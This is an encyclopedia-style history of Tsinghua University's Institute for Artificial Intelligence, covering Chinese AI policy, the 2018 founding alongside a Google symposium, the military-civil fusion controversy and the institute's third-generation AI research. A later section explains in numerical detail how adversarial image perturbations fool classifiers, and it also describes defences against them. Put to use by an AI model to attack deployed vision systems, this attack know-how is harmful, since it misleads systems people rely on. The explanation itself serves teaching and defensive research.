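# Founding and early history of the Tsinghua University Institute for Artificial Intelligence

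## National policy and AI research at Tsinghua before June 2018

Tsinghua University in Beijing founded its Institute for Artificial Intelligence (THUAI) on 28 June 2018 for research on the basic theory of AI and joint work between departments and companies. Its first dean was Zhang Bo, a computer scientist then in his early eighties. Andrew Yao, who had won the Turing Award in computer science, headed its academic committee, according to Synced's *Tsinghua University Launches Institute For AI; Hires Google’s Jeff Dean As Advisor* (2018).

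Tsinghua researchers had worked on AI for decades before the institute was founded in June 2018, but the Chinese government had made AI a national priority only eleven months earlier. By the spring of 2018, universities across China were opening AI schools and institutes within days of one another.

### The New Generation AI Development Plan

The State Council, China's cabinet, completed the New Generation AI Development Plan on 8 July 2017 and released it on 20 July. It described AI as a focus of international competition and a new engine for the economy. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the State Council put China second in the world for AI papers and patents, but conceded that the country lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far too few top researchers.

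The plan runs in three steps to 2030.

| Year | Aim for Chinese AI | Core AI industry | Related industries | Law and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Level with the most advanced countries overall | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | First ethical norms and rules, in some areas |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies lead the world | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | First set of AI laws; ability to assess AI security |
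| 2030 | China is the world's primary AI innovation centre | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | Fuller laws, norms and policies |

The yuan figures are targets for the size of the industry, not promises of public money. To meet them, the core industry would have to grow by about 21 percent a year for ten years. The State Council told agencies to make full use of existing budgets and attract private capital for funding.

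The State Council gave basic theory a large place in the plan and listed eight areas of it. Five have fairly clear uses: learning from big data, combining sight, sound and language, joining human and machine intelligence, coordinating large groups ("swarm intelligence"), and controlling autonomous vehicles and robots. The other three, advanced machine learning, brain-inspired computing and quantum computing, are more speculative. The State Council wanted machine learning systems that people can interpret and that generalise well to new cases, and big data methods driven by knowledge as well as by data. Both goals are close to what Zhang Bo later called third-generation AI.

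The State Council wanted universities to create AI majors, add places for master's and doctoral students, and offer "AI + X" training, in which students combine AI with another subject such as biology, law or psychology. Its plan also included an instruction directly relevant to THUAI, to "establish AI institutes as soon as possible in pilot institutions." Universities were to keep up regular contact with companies and military industry units so that AI research could move between civilian and military use.

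The State Council also wrote at some length about risk. In the first part of the plan it called AI a disruptive technology that might change employment, violate privacy and unsettle international relations, and it set the goal of "safe, reliable, and controllable" development. The fifth part has the practical measures:

- research on who bears civil and criminal responsibility when an AI system causes harm, and a system for tracing and accountability;
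- a code of conduct for the people who design AI products;
- test platforms and security certification, with supervision of both the design of a system and its use;
- work with other countries on shared problems, among them safety supervision and what the translators render as "robot alienation".

Officials were to concentrate on jobs in the near term and on social ethics in the long term. Nearly all of these provisions called for others to write rules later, and the plan itself placed no new duty on any developer. The word "controllable" should also be read alongside the State Council's other hopes for AI, which included promptly detecting changes in group psychology to help maintain social stability.

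### The Ministry of Education's action plan and the new institutes

Nine months later, on 2 April 2018, China's Ministry of Education issued its *Artificial Intelligence Innovation Action Plan for Institutions of Higher Education*, which gave universities detailed instructions for carrying out the State Council's plan. The ministry kept the State Council's three target dates. Universities were to have the basic research and teaching system in place by 2020, produce a number of original results of international significance by 2025, and be the main force behind China's AI innovation centres by 2030.

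It added numbers that officials could count. By 2020, China's Ministry of Education wanted:

- 100 "AI + X" majors;
- 50 world-class textbooks;
- 50 national-level open online courses;
- 50 AI schools, research institutes or interdisciplinary research centres.

The last target is loose, since a teaching school with hundreds of students and a small research centre count equally towards it. The ministry offered some new support, including more graduate places, but it also expected universities to rearrange what they already had. Its action plan has much less on safety than the State Council's plan, and none of the eighteen tasks in the action plan is about safety or ethics. The closest items are a call for think tanks on subjects such as employment, law and national security, and support for Chinese scholars who help to draft international AI rules.

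Tianjin University opened its School of Artificial Intelligence on 16 May 2018, at the 2nd World Intelligence Conference. In *TJU School of Artificial Intelligence Established*, the university attributed the school to the State Council's plan and the needs of the local AI industry, and promised it would be working by 2020. On 27 May, Hangzhou Dianzi University founded an AI institute with nearly 30 full-time staff, 6,000 square metres of space and more than 50 million yuan for research and construction. The names of its three research centres (big data intelligence, autonomous systems, human–machine hybrid intelligence) come almost word for word from the State Council's list of theory areas. The University of Science and Technology Beijing held the inaugural meeting of its AI institute on 21 July, three weeks after Tsinghua.

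Some universities had probably been preparing since the previous summer, and the ministry's target of 50 probably gave them a reason to hurry. At least the first of these foundings is unlikely to have been a response to the target, because six weeks is a short time to plan and staff a new school, and Tianjin cited the 2017 plan.

China Daily's *AI education booms as China cultivates talent* (2018), which covers THUAI's founding, includes an argument for leaving basic research to universities. Pan Gang, a researcher at Zhejiang University, described experiments in which electrodes in a rat's brain steer the animal through a maze. He said companies found such work unappealing because its uses were unclear, so universities should take the lead. Universities also struggled to train enough students. Zhou Zhihua, the head of Nanjing University's AI department, planned to admit 60 to 100 undergraduates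 that year but thought this far too few. Companies often hired AI students before they graduated.

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence opened on 14 November 2018 under the direction and with the support of the governments of Beijing and of Haidian, the district where Tsinghua has its campus. Its first dean was Huang Tiejun, a professor at Peking University (Deng, 2018, *Professor Huang Tiejun becomes the first dean of Beijing Academy*). The academy is separate from THUAI, though both set out to do basic research in Haidian.

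By June 2025, more than 50 Chinese universities had AI institutes, according to China Daily (2025). That is about the number the ministry had asked for, but the count came five years after the deadline, so it does not show whether universities met the target on time.

### What Tsinghua already had

Tsinghua started teaching computing in 1956, with a computer major in its radio department. Two years later it moved the major into a new Department of Automatic Control, which, after two name changes, became the Department of Computer Science and Technology in 1984. One division of that department, the Institute of Artificial Intelligence, is separate from THUAI.

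The university's main AI laboratory was the State Key Laboratory of Intelligent Technology and Systems. The Chinese government selects state key laboratories for support and inspects them periodically. The Tsinghua laboratory dates from July 1987 and opened to outside researchers in February 1990, after passing a national inspection. Expert groups from the National Natural Science Foundation of China evaluated it three times up to 2003 and gave it an A each time, according to Tsinghua University's *Key Laboratory of Intelligence Technology and System*. From 2004 it took part in setting up a larger national laboratory for information science at Tsinghua. It stayed close to the computer science department. In the 2012 editorial *Some research works in the State Key Laboratory of Intelligent Technology*, the editors Zhu Jun and Zhang Bo gave the laboratory and the department together as their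 address. Zhu, a machine learning researcher, had been publishing with Zhang since at least 2007.

Andrew Yao's group had a different origin. Yao joined Tsinghua in 2004 and started the "Yao Class", a selective undergraduate programme in computer science, in 2005. On 30 December 2010 the university established the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences, with Yao as its first dean, and inaugurated it two weeks later. The institute had one centre for theoretical computer science and another for quantum information. AI was not among its founding subjects, although Tsinghua University's *Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences* now lists it as one of three research areas. By 2018 Yao was moving toward AI, both at Tsinghua and elsewhere. Tsinghua University's *Turing AI Institute of Nanjing Officially Completed* (2018) reports that he spoke as president at the inauguration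 of that separate institute on 21 June, a week before THUAI opened.

The university had also set up a Center for Intelligent Autonomous Systems in 2017 to work on driverless vehicles and other unmanned machines. Tsinghua therefore already had AI researchers, but they were spread across several bodies, each with its own head and history. The university's leaders at the time favoured new institutions that cut across departments. At a Tsinghua event on 13 July, two weeks after THUAI's founding, Zhou Yu, the dean of the research office, said that there was now a consensus at the university in favour of interdisciplinary research and that this was leading to new research institutions (Tsinghua University, 2018).

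### Zhang Bo and quotient space theory

Zhang Bo was born in 1935 and comes from Fuqing, in the southeastern province of Fujian. He graduated from Tsinghua's Department of Automatic Control in 1958 and joined the staff the same year, sixty years before he became dean of THUAI. From February 1980 to February 1982 he was a visiting scholar at the University of Illinois, where he researched AI. His official Tsinghua biography, *张钹院士简介*, also lists him as a former director of the State Key Laboratory and a member of the robotics expert group in the 863 Programme, then the government's main high-technology research programme.

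In 1984 Zhang won the ICL European Artificial Intelligence Prize. The University of Hamburg, which gave him an honorary doctorate in 2011, mentioned the prize in its speech of praise for him. Tsinghua University's *Bo ZHANG* also lists ministry prizes for heuristic search in 1987 and for robot planning in 1991 and 1993. In 1995 he received a third-class National Natural Science Award for his theory of hierarchical problem solving and became an academician of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The title of academician, also held by members of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, is the highest scientific honour in China. He advised Microsoft Research Asia from 1997.

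The prize-winning theory grew into what Zhang and his long-time co-author Ling Zhang, of Anhui University, call quotient space theory. It starts from the observation, described in *Quotient space based multi-granular computing* (Zhang and Zhang, 2005), that human problem solvers can view the world in more or less detail and move easily between the levels. Someone planning a trip across a country, for example, thinks first about cities and only later about streets. The theory is an attempt to give computers the same ability, with a mathematical account of when such a shortcut is safe.

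*Quotient Space Based Multi-granular Analysis* (Zhang and Zhang, 2007) sets out a version in which a problem has three parts, written (X, f, T). X is the set of elements in the problem, f gives their properties, and T is the structure that relates them, such as which places are next to each other. To make a coarser version of the problem, the solver groups the elements of X, treats each group as a single element, and works out the properties and structure that the groups inherit. Mathematicians call the set of groups a quotient set, which is where the name comes from. The solver can repeat the step to get even coarser versions.

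Suppose a robot has to cross a building with ten rooms, and its software divides the floor of each room into 10,000 small squares. Searching for a path at the level of squares involves 100,000 squares, while searching at the coarser level involves only the ten rooms and the doors between them. *Quotient Space Based Problem Solving* (Zhang and Zhang, 2014) uses a similar example.

The software first checks whether a chain of open doors leads from the robot's room to its goal. If none does, there is no path of squares either, and the search can stop. Zhang and Zhang call this property "falsity preserving", meaning that a "no" at the coarse level is also a "no" at the fine level. If there is a chain through, say, four rooms, the software has to search 40,000 squares instead of 100,000, and it can search them one room at a time, from door to door.

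A "yes" is less reliable. A bookcase might cut one of the four rooms in half, with a door on each side. The map of rooms would still show a route through that room, but the robot couldn't follow it. The solution is to choose regions so that the robot can reach every part of a region from every other part, which here means counting the divided room as two. Then a route on the coarse map does guarantee a real one, so the map is "truth preserving" as well. Much of the theory is about how to build coarse versions with these two properties, because without them a coarse version may reduce computation but give wrong answers.

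This is an older kind of AI, in which a person describes the problem to the computer and the computer reasons about it without learning from data. During the 1990s Zhang also published on the mathematics of neural networks, including how hard it is for some types of network to learn. From 2007 he and Zhu Jun wrote a series of papers on machine learning, with uses such as extracting information from web pages. He had therefore worked on both reasoning from knowledge and learning from data well before he proposed, as dean, to combine them.

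## The founding on 28 June 2018

Tsinghua held the founding ceremony for THUAI together with the opening of the Tsinghua-Google AI Symposium, a two-day conference with 22 speakers and 400 attendees. You Zheng, a vice president of the university, announced the institute. That day, Jeff Dean, the head of AI at Google, joined a committee that advises Tsinghua on computer science. One attendee later wrote a long account of the talks in Chinese, *笔记:清华-谷歌人工智能研讨会(Tsinghua-Google AI Symposium)*.

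Google was trying to build ties with Chinese researchers at the time. In December 2017 it had announced an AI research centre in Beijing, its first in Asia. Google (2017) promised that the centre would do basic research, sponsor AI conferences, and work closely with the Chinese research community. Fei-Fei Li, who led the centre, told the audience at Tsinghua that "AI has no boundaries", according to Synced. A week later, Tsinghua University (2018) listed the event on its news site under a headline about the joint symposium with Google.

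### Aims

Tsinghua said in its official statement, paraphrased by Synced, that it wanted a world-class research centre that would produce technical breakthroughs, bring disciplines together, train top AI researchers and lead in working with companies. These aims are broad enough to suit almost any university AI institute of 2018, and the press reports mention no targets or dates.

The emphasis on basic theory is more distinctive. Tsinghua's president, Qiu Yong, argued that AI still had no fundamental theoretical framework and that "it cannot advance without theoretical innovation." He thought universities had a unique advantage in this kind of research and should therefore play a central role in AI.

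Qiu's first claim was fair. In 2018 engineers could train a neural network to recognise faces or translate sentences without being able to explain in any general way why it worked so well. His second claim is more doubtful, because much of the progress of the preceding years had come from faster computers and larger datasets, while theory lagged behind. Jeff Dean made a version of this point at the symposium. Pan Gang of Zhejiang University had a similar view to Qiu's about the advantage of universities, but Google had just opened a centre for basic AI research in the same city, so companies were doing such research too.

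Tsinghua also planned for the institute to work with other Tsinghua departments and with companies on core algorithms and new types of AI hardware. Synced named four companies: Google, the internet company Tencent, the search engine company Sogou, and "Horizontal Robotics", which is presumably Horizon Robotics, a Beijing maker of AI chips. The announcement coverage has no details of contracts, sums of money or joint projects with any of them.

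The State Council had asked for exactly this sort of institute in the New Generation AI Development Plan, but the reported parts of Tsinghua's statement on THUAI, including Qiu's remarks, do not cite the plan. VentureBeat mentioned it when covering the announcement, but as the reporter's own background. Qiu's complaint was also about the whole field of AI, in every country, whereas the State Council's was about China's own weakness in basic theory.

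The plan probably still influenced the founding, since the timing and the choice of basic theory both fit. Three weeks before the ceremony, You Zheng, the official who announced the institute, had published an article on how Tsinghua's AI research served what he called China's "AI superpower strategy".

Boynton (2018) noted in *Tsinghua Uni Founds AI Research Institute Lead by CAS Academician* that other Chinese universities had set up specialist AI departments or institutes before Tsinghua did, even though CSRankings, a website that ranks computer science departments, put Tsinghua first in China and second in the world for AI research. According to an education ministry official, 71 Chinese colleges already offered AI courses by December 2017.

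### Leadership and committees

Three people had leading roles in THUAI, and Jeff Dean was not among them.

| Person | Position | Body it belonged to |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang Bo | Dean | THUAI |
| Andrew Yao | Director of the academic committee | THUAI |
| You Zheng | Chair of the management committee (by January 2019) | THUAI |
| Jeff Dean | Member of the Advisory Committee on Computer Science | Tsinghua University |

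Yao was still running the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and the new Nanjing Turing AI Institute. You Zheng had attended a ceremony for the Nanjing institute on 20 April, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua-Nanjing Joint Establishment of Nanjing Turing AI Institute* (2018). Academic committees at Chinese universities usually advise on research directions and standards and leave daily management to the dean, so Yao could probably combine the THUAI post with his other two.

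The evidence for the management committee comes from seven months after the founding. In a news item about the opening of a THUAI research centre on 21 January 2019, Tsinghua University (2019) identified You as chair of the institute's management committee and Zhang as dean. On the same day, You chaired a meeting of the management and academic committees of a Tsinghua research centre for flexible electronics. He also headed that centre's management committee, while a senior scientist headed its academic committee. Tsinghua therefore seems to have routinely put a vice president in charge of administration and an eminent researcher in charge of academic questions at its new research bodies, so THUAI may have had its management committee from the start.

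Press reports of the founding don't give THUAI's budget, staff numbers or legal status, whereas Hangzhou Dianzi University had given figures for both staff and money when it founded its AI institute a month earlier. THUAI was probably a unit of the university without a separate legal identity, since its leaders were Tsinghua professors and a Tsinghua vice president. Without a headcount, it is hard to tell whether THUAI began as a new organisation with its own researchers or was largely a new name and a set of committees for people who already worked in other departments.

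Several accounts of the day got Jeff Dean's role wrong, or made it easy to misunderstand. Boynton wrote that Yao and Dean would both support the institute "through committee roles", which sounds as though they had similar positions. The attendee's notes name the right committee in the opening paragraph but later put Dean on an advisory committee of the new institute. They also call Zhang the dean of a "Tsinghua-Google" AI institute. NTD's *Google’s China Ties in AI Research Eyed* goes further, repeating The Epoch Times's claim that Google founded a new AI research body with Tsinghua in June 2018. Tsinghua founded the institute, while Google co-hosted the symposium and was one of several prospective partners.

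Dean's committee belonged to the university's computer science programme. A listing on the news site of Tsinghua University (2018) shows that the committee held its second meeting that September. Tsinghua University's *Members of the Advisory Board*, a page on the computer science department's website, covers what is probably the same body under another English name, the "Foreign Advisory Board". Dean's seat gave him a formal link to Tsinghua but no authority over THUAI.

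### Zhang Bo and Jeff Dean on deep learning

Zhang called his symposium talk "Towards a Real Artificial Intelligence". His main example was object recognition, in which a computer identifies what is in a picture. Engineers train such a system on many labelled pictures until it can tell which patterns go with the labels "dog" and "cat". Zhang said that the result is only a mechanical classifier, very different from human perception, and that it can separate dogs from cats without understanding what either is.

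Zhang thought that AI of this kind could do well under four conditions: an ideal setting, no change, clear information, and a single task. Sorting well-lit photographs of products in a warehouse comes close to meeting all four. Driving through a crowded street meets none of them, because other people move unpredictably, a parked van may hide a child, and the driver has to do several things at once. He argued that getting beyond these conditions would require "real" AI that understands. The attendee's short notes on the talk give no method for building it.

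Jeff Dean was far more optimistic about existing methods in his talk, "Deep Learning to Solve Challenging Problems". Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data. Dean explained that the basic idea was old and that the recent breakthroughs came from having enough computing power to make deep learning much more accurate than older methods. He went through 14 great engineering problems for the twenty-first century, listed by American engineers in 2008, and said that deep learning could help with five of them, including health care, city infrastructure and understanding the brain. He added two problems of his own, communicating across languages and building flexible, general-purpose AI systems.

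Dean presented many results. Google's software could detect diabetic eye disease in images of the retina more accurately than doctors, and could predict a patient's risk of heart disease from the same kind of image. Waymo's driverless cars were getting close to practical use. Google was also working with the Max Planck Society, a German research organisation, to reconstruct networks of brain cells from microscope images. Dean told the audience that anyone who had not yet considered deep learning almost certainly should.

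Zhang could have accepted nearly all of this. Most of Dean's examples were single tasks with plenty of data and a clear right answer, which is where Zhang thought current AI worked. The heart disease result fits his view less well, because doctors had not known that retinal images contained this information. The software had found something new, so "mechanical classifier" seems a rather dismissive name for it. But software can find that two things go together without understanding why, and Zhang's complaint was about understanding.

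Fei-Fei Li's talk included some evidence for Zhang's side, though she did not present it that way. Her team at Stanford University was putting sensors in hospitals and care homes so that computers could check, for example, whether staff washed their hands before entering a patient's room. The ceiling sensors recorded people from angles rare in ordinary video. Patients did things missing from the training data, such as sleeping on the floor. Falls, which the team particularly wanted to detect, were too uncommon to supply many examples. Li proposed addressing these problems with more machine learning, including methods that learn from unlabelled video or reuse what a system has learned on another task.

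Zhang and Dean therefore disagreed mainly about what to do next. Dean wanted to apply deep learning to more problems, with better hardware and software, and thought it could help to solve general-purpose AI. Zhang thought that classifiers would not lead to understanding and that AI needed a different foundation. His view fits Qiu's case for the institute, since a university has more reason to set up a centre for basic theory if existing methods are close to their limits.

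### Google and military research at Tsinghua

Within three weeks of the ceremony, American critics were asking whether Google's work with Chinese partners might help the Chinese military. They were concerned about military-civil fusion, a national policy under which China expects universities and companies to contribute research with both commercial and military uses.

The main evidence about Tsinghua came from You Zheng's article of 8 June 2018 on the university's part in military-civil fusion. Elsa Kania, a specialist on the Chinese military, published a translation in July, CNAS's *Tsinghua's Approach to Military-Civil Fusion in Artificial Intelligence* (2018). In it, You writes that Tsinghua is "duty bound" to serve the AI superpower strategy, and he uses Zhang Bo's team as an example of what the university can offer. The team had taken on a project on AI for future "human-machine cooperative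 (combat) operations". Its total funding of over 100 million yuan (about $15 million) came from a defence innovation programme under the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces.

You also praised the team's research on adversarial attacks. An attacker makes small, often unnoticeable changes to an image that cause a classifier to give the wrong answer. Zhang's team had won all three first places in Google's international competition on attack and defence methods. The same techniques could protect a driverless car from a doctored road sign or help a weapon to recognise its target, so civilian research of this kind is difficult to separate from military research.

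Axios' *The devil's bargain for AI companies working in China* (2018) presented You's account of military-civil fusion alongside Google's Beijing centre and Jeff Dean's new seat on the Tsinghua committee. It also quoted Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who had said that "anything" going on at the Beijing centre would be "used by the military." Work gave no example. Google did not respond to Axios' request for comment.

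Google had recently decided to leave Project Maven, in which it helped the Pentagon analyse drone video, after its employees protested. Critics saw the company as refusing to help the American military while indirectly helping the Chinese one.

The dispute grew in March 2019. General Joseph Dunford, the highest-ranking officer in the US armed forces, told a Senate committee on 14 March that American companies working in China gave the Chinese military an indirect benefit, then said it was really "more of a direct benefit". President Trump accused Google on Twitter of helping China's military. Google replied that it was not working with the Chinese military but was working with the US government, including the Department of Defense, on cybersecurity, recruiting and health care. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, met Dunford in Washington on 27 March and also spoke to Trump, who afterwards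 tweeted that Pichai was "totally committed" to the US military.

Google's reply did not fully answer Dunford's complaint, which was about what happened to the technology afterwards. A company can truthfully say that it does not work with an army while its partners do. But the critics had little evidence that the Chinese military had benefited. In IEEE Spectrum's *Pentagon Warns Silicon Valley About Aiding Chinese Military*, Kania said there was no definitive evidence in open sources that Google's activities in China had directly benefited Chinese military technology. She still thought it noteworthy that Tsinghua and Fudan University, which she described as current or potential partners of Google, were committed to military-civil fusion. She added that the same risks applied to many other companies and universities.

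The evidence about Tsinghua as a whole is strong, since You, one of its vice presidents, wrote publicly that it supported the policy and took military money for AI research. THUAI is connected through Zhang, who led the team with the military project and became the institute's dean, and through You, who later chaired its management committee. The project was under way before THUAI existed, and neither You's account nor the American criticism shows that the institute took it over or received any of the money. There is also no evidence that Google's staff or software contributed to the project. Work and Dunford were criticising Google's activities in China in general, and neither mentioned THUAI in the remarks above.

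Google disbanded its Beijing centre in 2019, two years after announcing it. In a note added to the original announcement, Google calls the centre small and says the company does no AI research in China, but gives no reason for the closure.

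## Research centres and the third-generation AI programme, 2019 to 2020

THUAI was opening research centres in 2019, the year Google disbanded its Beijing centre. By late September, THUAI had at least eight.

### The centres

| Centre | Opened | Head |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Intelligence | 21 January 2019 | – |
| Fundamental Theories | 13 May 2019 | Zhu Jun |
| Intelligent Robotics | By 30 May 2019 | – |
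| Visual Intelligence | 21 June 2019 | Deng Zhidong |
| Big Data Intelligence | 23 September 2019 | – |
| Intelligent Human–Computer Interaction | Date unclear | Shi Yuanchun |

The robotics centre appears only as a headline in a news list from Tsinghua University (2019). More is known about the visual centre because ADVANCE.AI, which sells anti-fraud software in Southeast Asia, spoke at its opening and wrote about the day. The company's *Tsinghua University established the Visual Intelligence Research Center* (2019) describes a centre for "trusted and safe" machine vision, with uses in manufacturing and medicine. Huawei and the face recognition company SenseTime also took part. The big data centre had a wider remit, which was to combine data science with cognitive and social science, according to Xinhua's *Tsinghua University Unveils Research Center on Big Data Intelligence* (2019). By the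 time it opened, THUAI also had an executive vice dean, Sun Maosong, as a notice from Tsinghua University (2019) shows.

ADVANCE.AI called the visual centre the institute's seventh. Only four of the centres in the table had definitely opened by that day, so three others must have opened too, and Shi Yuanchun's centre was probably one of them.

Most of the eight centres probably started with existing staff, which makes such rapid growth less remarkable. Shi had taught at Tsinghua since 1993. According to her Tsinghua profile, she ran an institute for human–computer interaction and media integration from 2003 to 2018, so she left that post in the year THUAI was founded and took up another on nearly the same subject. Zhu Jun, a regular co-author of Zhang Bo's, had also studied at Tsinghua. ADVANCE.AI described the visual centre's purpose as partly "to integrate resources", which also suggests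 that existing staff were regrouped.

*迈向第三代人工智能* ("Toward the third generation of artificial intelligence"), a 2020 article by Zhang, Zhu and Su Hang, provides similar evidence. All three gave THUAI as their address, but their biographies at the end put them in the computer science department. The centres therefore seem to have given existing teams a second affiliation and a common name. Some new people may have come too, since Zhu hoped to attract researchers from around the world.

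### The knowledge computing platform

Tsinghua opened the Knowledge Intelligence centre together with THUKC, a free online platform for "knowledge computing". Its main contents were knowledge graphs.

A knowledge graph stores facts as things joined by named links. For example, it might record that Tsinghua University is in Beijing and that Beijing is the capital of China. A program can follow the two links to conclude that Tsinghua is in China, even if nobody entered that fact, and can show which links it used. A neural network might give the same answer after training on a lot of text, but what it has learned is spread over millions of numbers, so it is much harder to trace where the answer came from.

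Xinhua's *Chinese university unveils open platform for AI knowledge computing* (2019) lists three resources on the platform:

- **HowNet** covers the meanings of words in Chinese and English. It breaks each meaning down into small units called sememes, so an entry for "boy" might combine "human", "male" and "young".
- **XLORE** covers general knowledge, from Wikipedia and its Chinese counterpart Baidu Baike.
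- **AMiner** is an information service for science and technology, covering more than 200 million research papers.

According to an attendee's notes, *清华大学AI研究院知识智能研究中心发布会的记录* (2019), XLORE had about 2.47 million concepts (such as "university"), 16.28 million instances (such as Tsinghua), 446,000 attributes and relations (such as "located in") and 2.6 million links between entries in different languages.

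Zhang said at the launch that deep learning was limited by its reliance on data and needed large amounts of high-quality knowledge to support it. According to the attendee's notes, Huang Minlie, a Tsinghua language researcher, listed three basic problems with neural networks that write text: they lacked real understanding, were inconsistent over long passages, and had poor logic. He proposed a new design combining symbolic knowledge, planning and neural computing.

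### Third-generation AI

Zhang announced a programme along these lines on 13 May 2019, at the opening of the Fundamental Theories centre. He divided the history of AI into generations, as reported in Xinhua's *Chinese university aims to bring trust, resilience to next-generation AI* (2019).

First-generation AI ran on knowledge that researchers wrote down as logical rules. It could solve well-defined problems but could not learn. Second-generation AI learns from data. Engineers train a system on one set of examples and test it on another. Zhang saw two weaknesses in this approach. People could not explain why the systems did so well or predict when they would fail, and the systems were not robust, meaning they did not perform acceptably in the worst cases. He wanted a third generation without these weaknesses, particularly for uses where safety or security was at stake. He said Tsinghua researchers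 had been discussing the idea since 2014.

Zhu promised researchers at the new centre a relaxed academic environment and planned a large open AI meeting every year. He set no deadlines for results, because progress in basic theory was hard to predict.

### How a sloth becomes a racing car

Xinhua illustrated the robustness problem with an adversarial example, a photograph of a sloth altered so that an AI system mistakes it for a racing car. The example came from the AI company DeepMind. Six weeks earlier, *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) had shown a classifier that labelled the original picture "three-toed sloth" and the altered one "race car", with more than 99% confidence in both cases. No pixel differed by more than 0.0078. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, that is about two of the 255 steps of brightness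 in an ordinary digital image.

A much simpler classifier, with made-up numbers, shows how such small changes can have a large effect. Suppose a picture has 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 150,528 numbers. The classifier multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. A negative total means "sloth", a positive total means "racing car", and a total further from zero means more confidence. The original photograph has a total of −4.6, which corresponds to 99% confidence in "sloth".

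The attacker raises every number that has a positive weight by 0.0078 and lowers every number that has a negative weight by the same amount. If the weights have an average size of 0.01, each change adds only 0.000078 to the total, but all 150,528 changes together add about 11.7. The new total is 7.1, or 99.9% confidence in "racing car". Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the total by only about 0.03. This is why a classifier can label a grainy photograph correctly and still mislabel a carefully altered one.

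Real networks have many layers and do much more than add up pixels, but for very small changes they behave roughly like this simple one. An attacker with access to the network can work out which way to change each pixel using the same kind of calculation engineers use to train a network.

Zhang, Zhu and Su gave an example from their own group. Inception v3, an image classifier developed at Google, recognised a photograph of the Alps with 94.39% confidence. The group's attack altered the photograph in ten small steps, recalculating the change each time and carrying over some of the direction of earlier steps. People could not see the difference, but the network classified the altered photograph as a dog with 99.99% confidence.

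Zhang, Zhu and Su thought that such failures came from what networks learn. They examined one unit in another network that responded strongly to a small patch of a bird's head. The network relied on that patch to recognise birds, so it also classified altered pictures of people, beer bottles and horses as birds when they activated the same unit. A person recognises a bird by meaningful parts, such as wings and a beak, but the three researchers thought the network had learned only fragments that often recur in pictures of birds.

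### Defences and RealAI

One way to defend a classifier is to clean each picture before classifying it. Ordinary cleaning software is designed to bring every pixel close to its original value, but it leaves small errors, and the network's layers can magnify what remains of the attack.

The Tsinghua group built a different kind of cleaner, the high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD). They trained it by running the original picture and the cleaned one through most of the classifier, then adjusting the denoiser until the upper layers responded to both in nearly the same way. The finished denoiser estimates the attacker's noise and subtracts it from the picture. It can be added to a classifier without changing the classifier. HGD won the defence contest in the 2017 competition that You Zheng praised in his article on military-civil fusion, and another contest in Las Vegas in 2018.

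The group also worked on ensembles, in which several networks classify the same picture and combine their answers. Ensembles give limited protection against attacks because similar networks tend to make the same mistakes. The group's method, adaptive diversity promoting training, rewards the networks for giving the same correct answer but differing on which wrong answers are most likely. This makes it harder for an attacker to alter a picture of the Alps so that all the networks classify it as a dog.

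Zhang, Zhu and Su acknowledged that most defences relied on trial and error and that new attacks often broke them quickly. Kohli and colleagues had similarly found that many models that seemed robust against weak attacks had almost zero accuracy against stronger ones. HGD's prizes therefore show that it worked well against the attacks of 2017 and 2018, but not that it was secure.

RealAI, a security company that came out of the institute, sells tools for finding weaknesses in AI models and protecting them from attack.

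### Joining symbols and neural networks

The 2020 article is the fullest account of third-generation AI. Its main proposal is to use knowledge, data, algorithms and computing power together. According to the article, earlier AI used only three of these at a time.

Their example for the first generation is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. It combined knowledge drawn from 700,000 games by masters with a search algorithm and a fast computer. Their example for the second is AlphaGo, a Google program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. It also had algorithms and computing power, but relied on data instead of knowledge. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned from about 100 million games against itself. By the authors' count, people have played only about 30 million games in the history of Go.

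The authors described three designs for putting the ingredients together.

| Design | How it works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-space | Neural networks handle perception, symbols handle reasoning, and information passes both ways | Turning what a network detects into meaningful symbols |
| Single-space | Words and other symbols become lists of numbers, and neural networks do everything | Meaning is lost in the conversion, and deep learning's weaknesses remain |
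| Triple-space | Combines the other two designs | Inherits both sets of problems |

The dual-space design is closer to the paper's account of how the brain works. Such a system would learn to pick out a dog's legs, head and tail, combine them into the symbol "dog", and reason with it. The symbol would have a meaning for the machine itself, whereas in older AI a programmer had to supply the meaning. The paper acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to do this properly. One of the researchers' own networks learned to respond to whole outlines of faces, cars, elephants and birds, but not to their separate parts.

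They had a working example of the single-space design, a system that answers textbook questions using a picture and a passage of text. One question is how many types of layer lie below the continental crust, with 1, 2 and 3 as the possible answers.

The system first turns every word into a vector, which is a list of numbers. It learns the vectors by predicting which words occur near each other. To find the probability that word *c* appears near word *w*, it multiplies their vectors together number by number, adds up the results to get a score, and compares that score with the scores of all other words:

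probability of *c* near *w* = exp(score of *c* with *w*) ÷ sum of exp(score of each word with *w*)

Suppose "crust" has the vector (2, 1), "continental" has (1, 1) and "piano" has (−1, 0). The score of "continental" with "crust" is 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3, and the score of "piano" is −2. If these were the only two candidates, "continental" would get a probability of about 99.3%. Training adjusts the vectors until word pairs that occur together get high probabilities. Words with similar meanings tend to have similar neighbours, so they end up with similar vectors.

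The remaining steps are:

1. An image network turns the picture into vectors too.
2. The system finds keywords in the question and the passage, here "crust", "continental" and "layers".
3. It uses the keywords to find the parts of the picture that matter most.
4. It combines the vectors from the text with those from the picture.
5. It compares the result with a vector for each possible answer and chooses the closest, which is 2.

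The answer was right, but the authors reported that on multiple-choice questions in general such systems did only slightly better than random guessing.

They also tried to make networks easier to explain. In one project they drew understandable topics from written descriptions of pictures and videos, then penalised the network during training whenever its internal features strayed from those topics. A person could then trace a decision back to a named topic. This is more convincing than explaining a network after training because, as they pointed out, an explanation imposed afterwards may not match how the network works.

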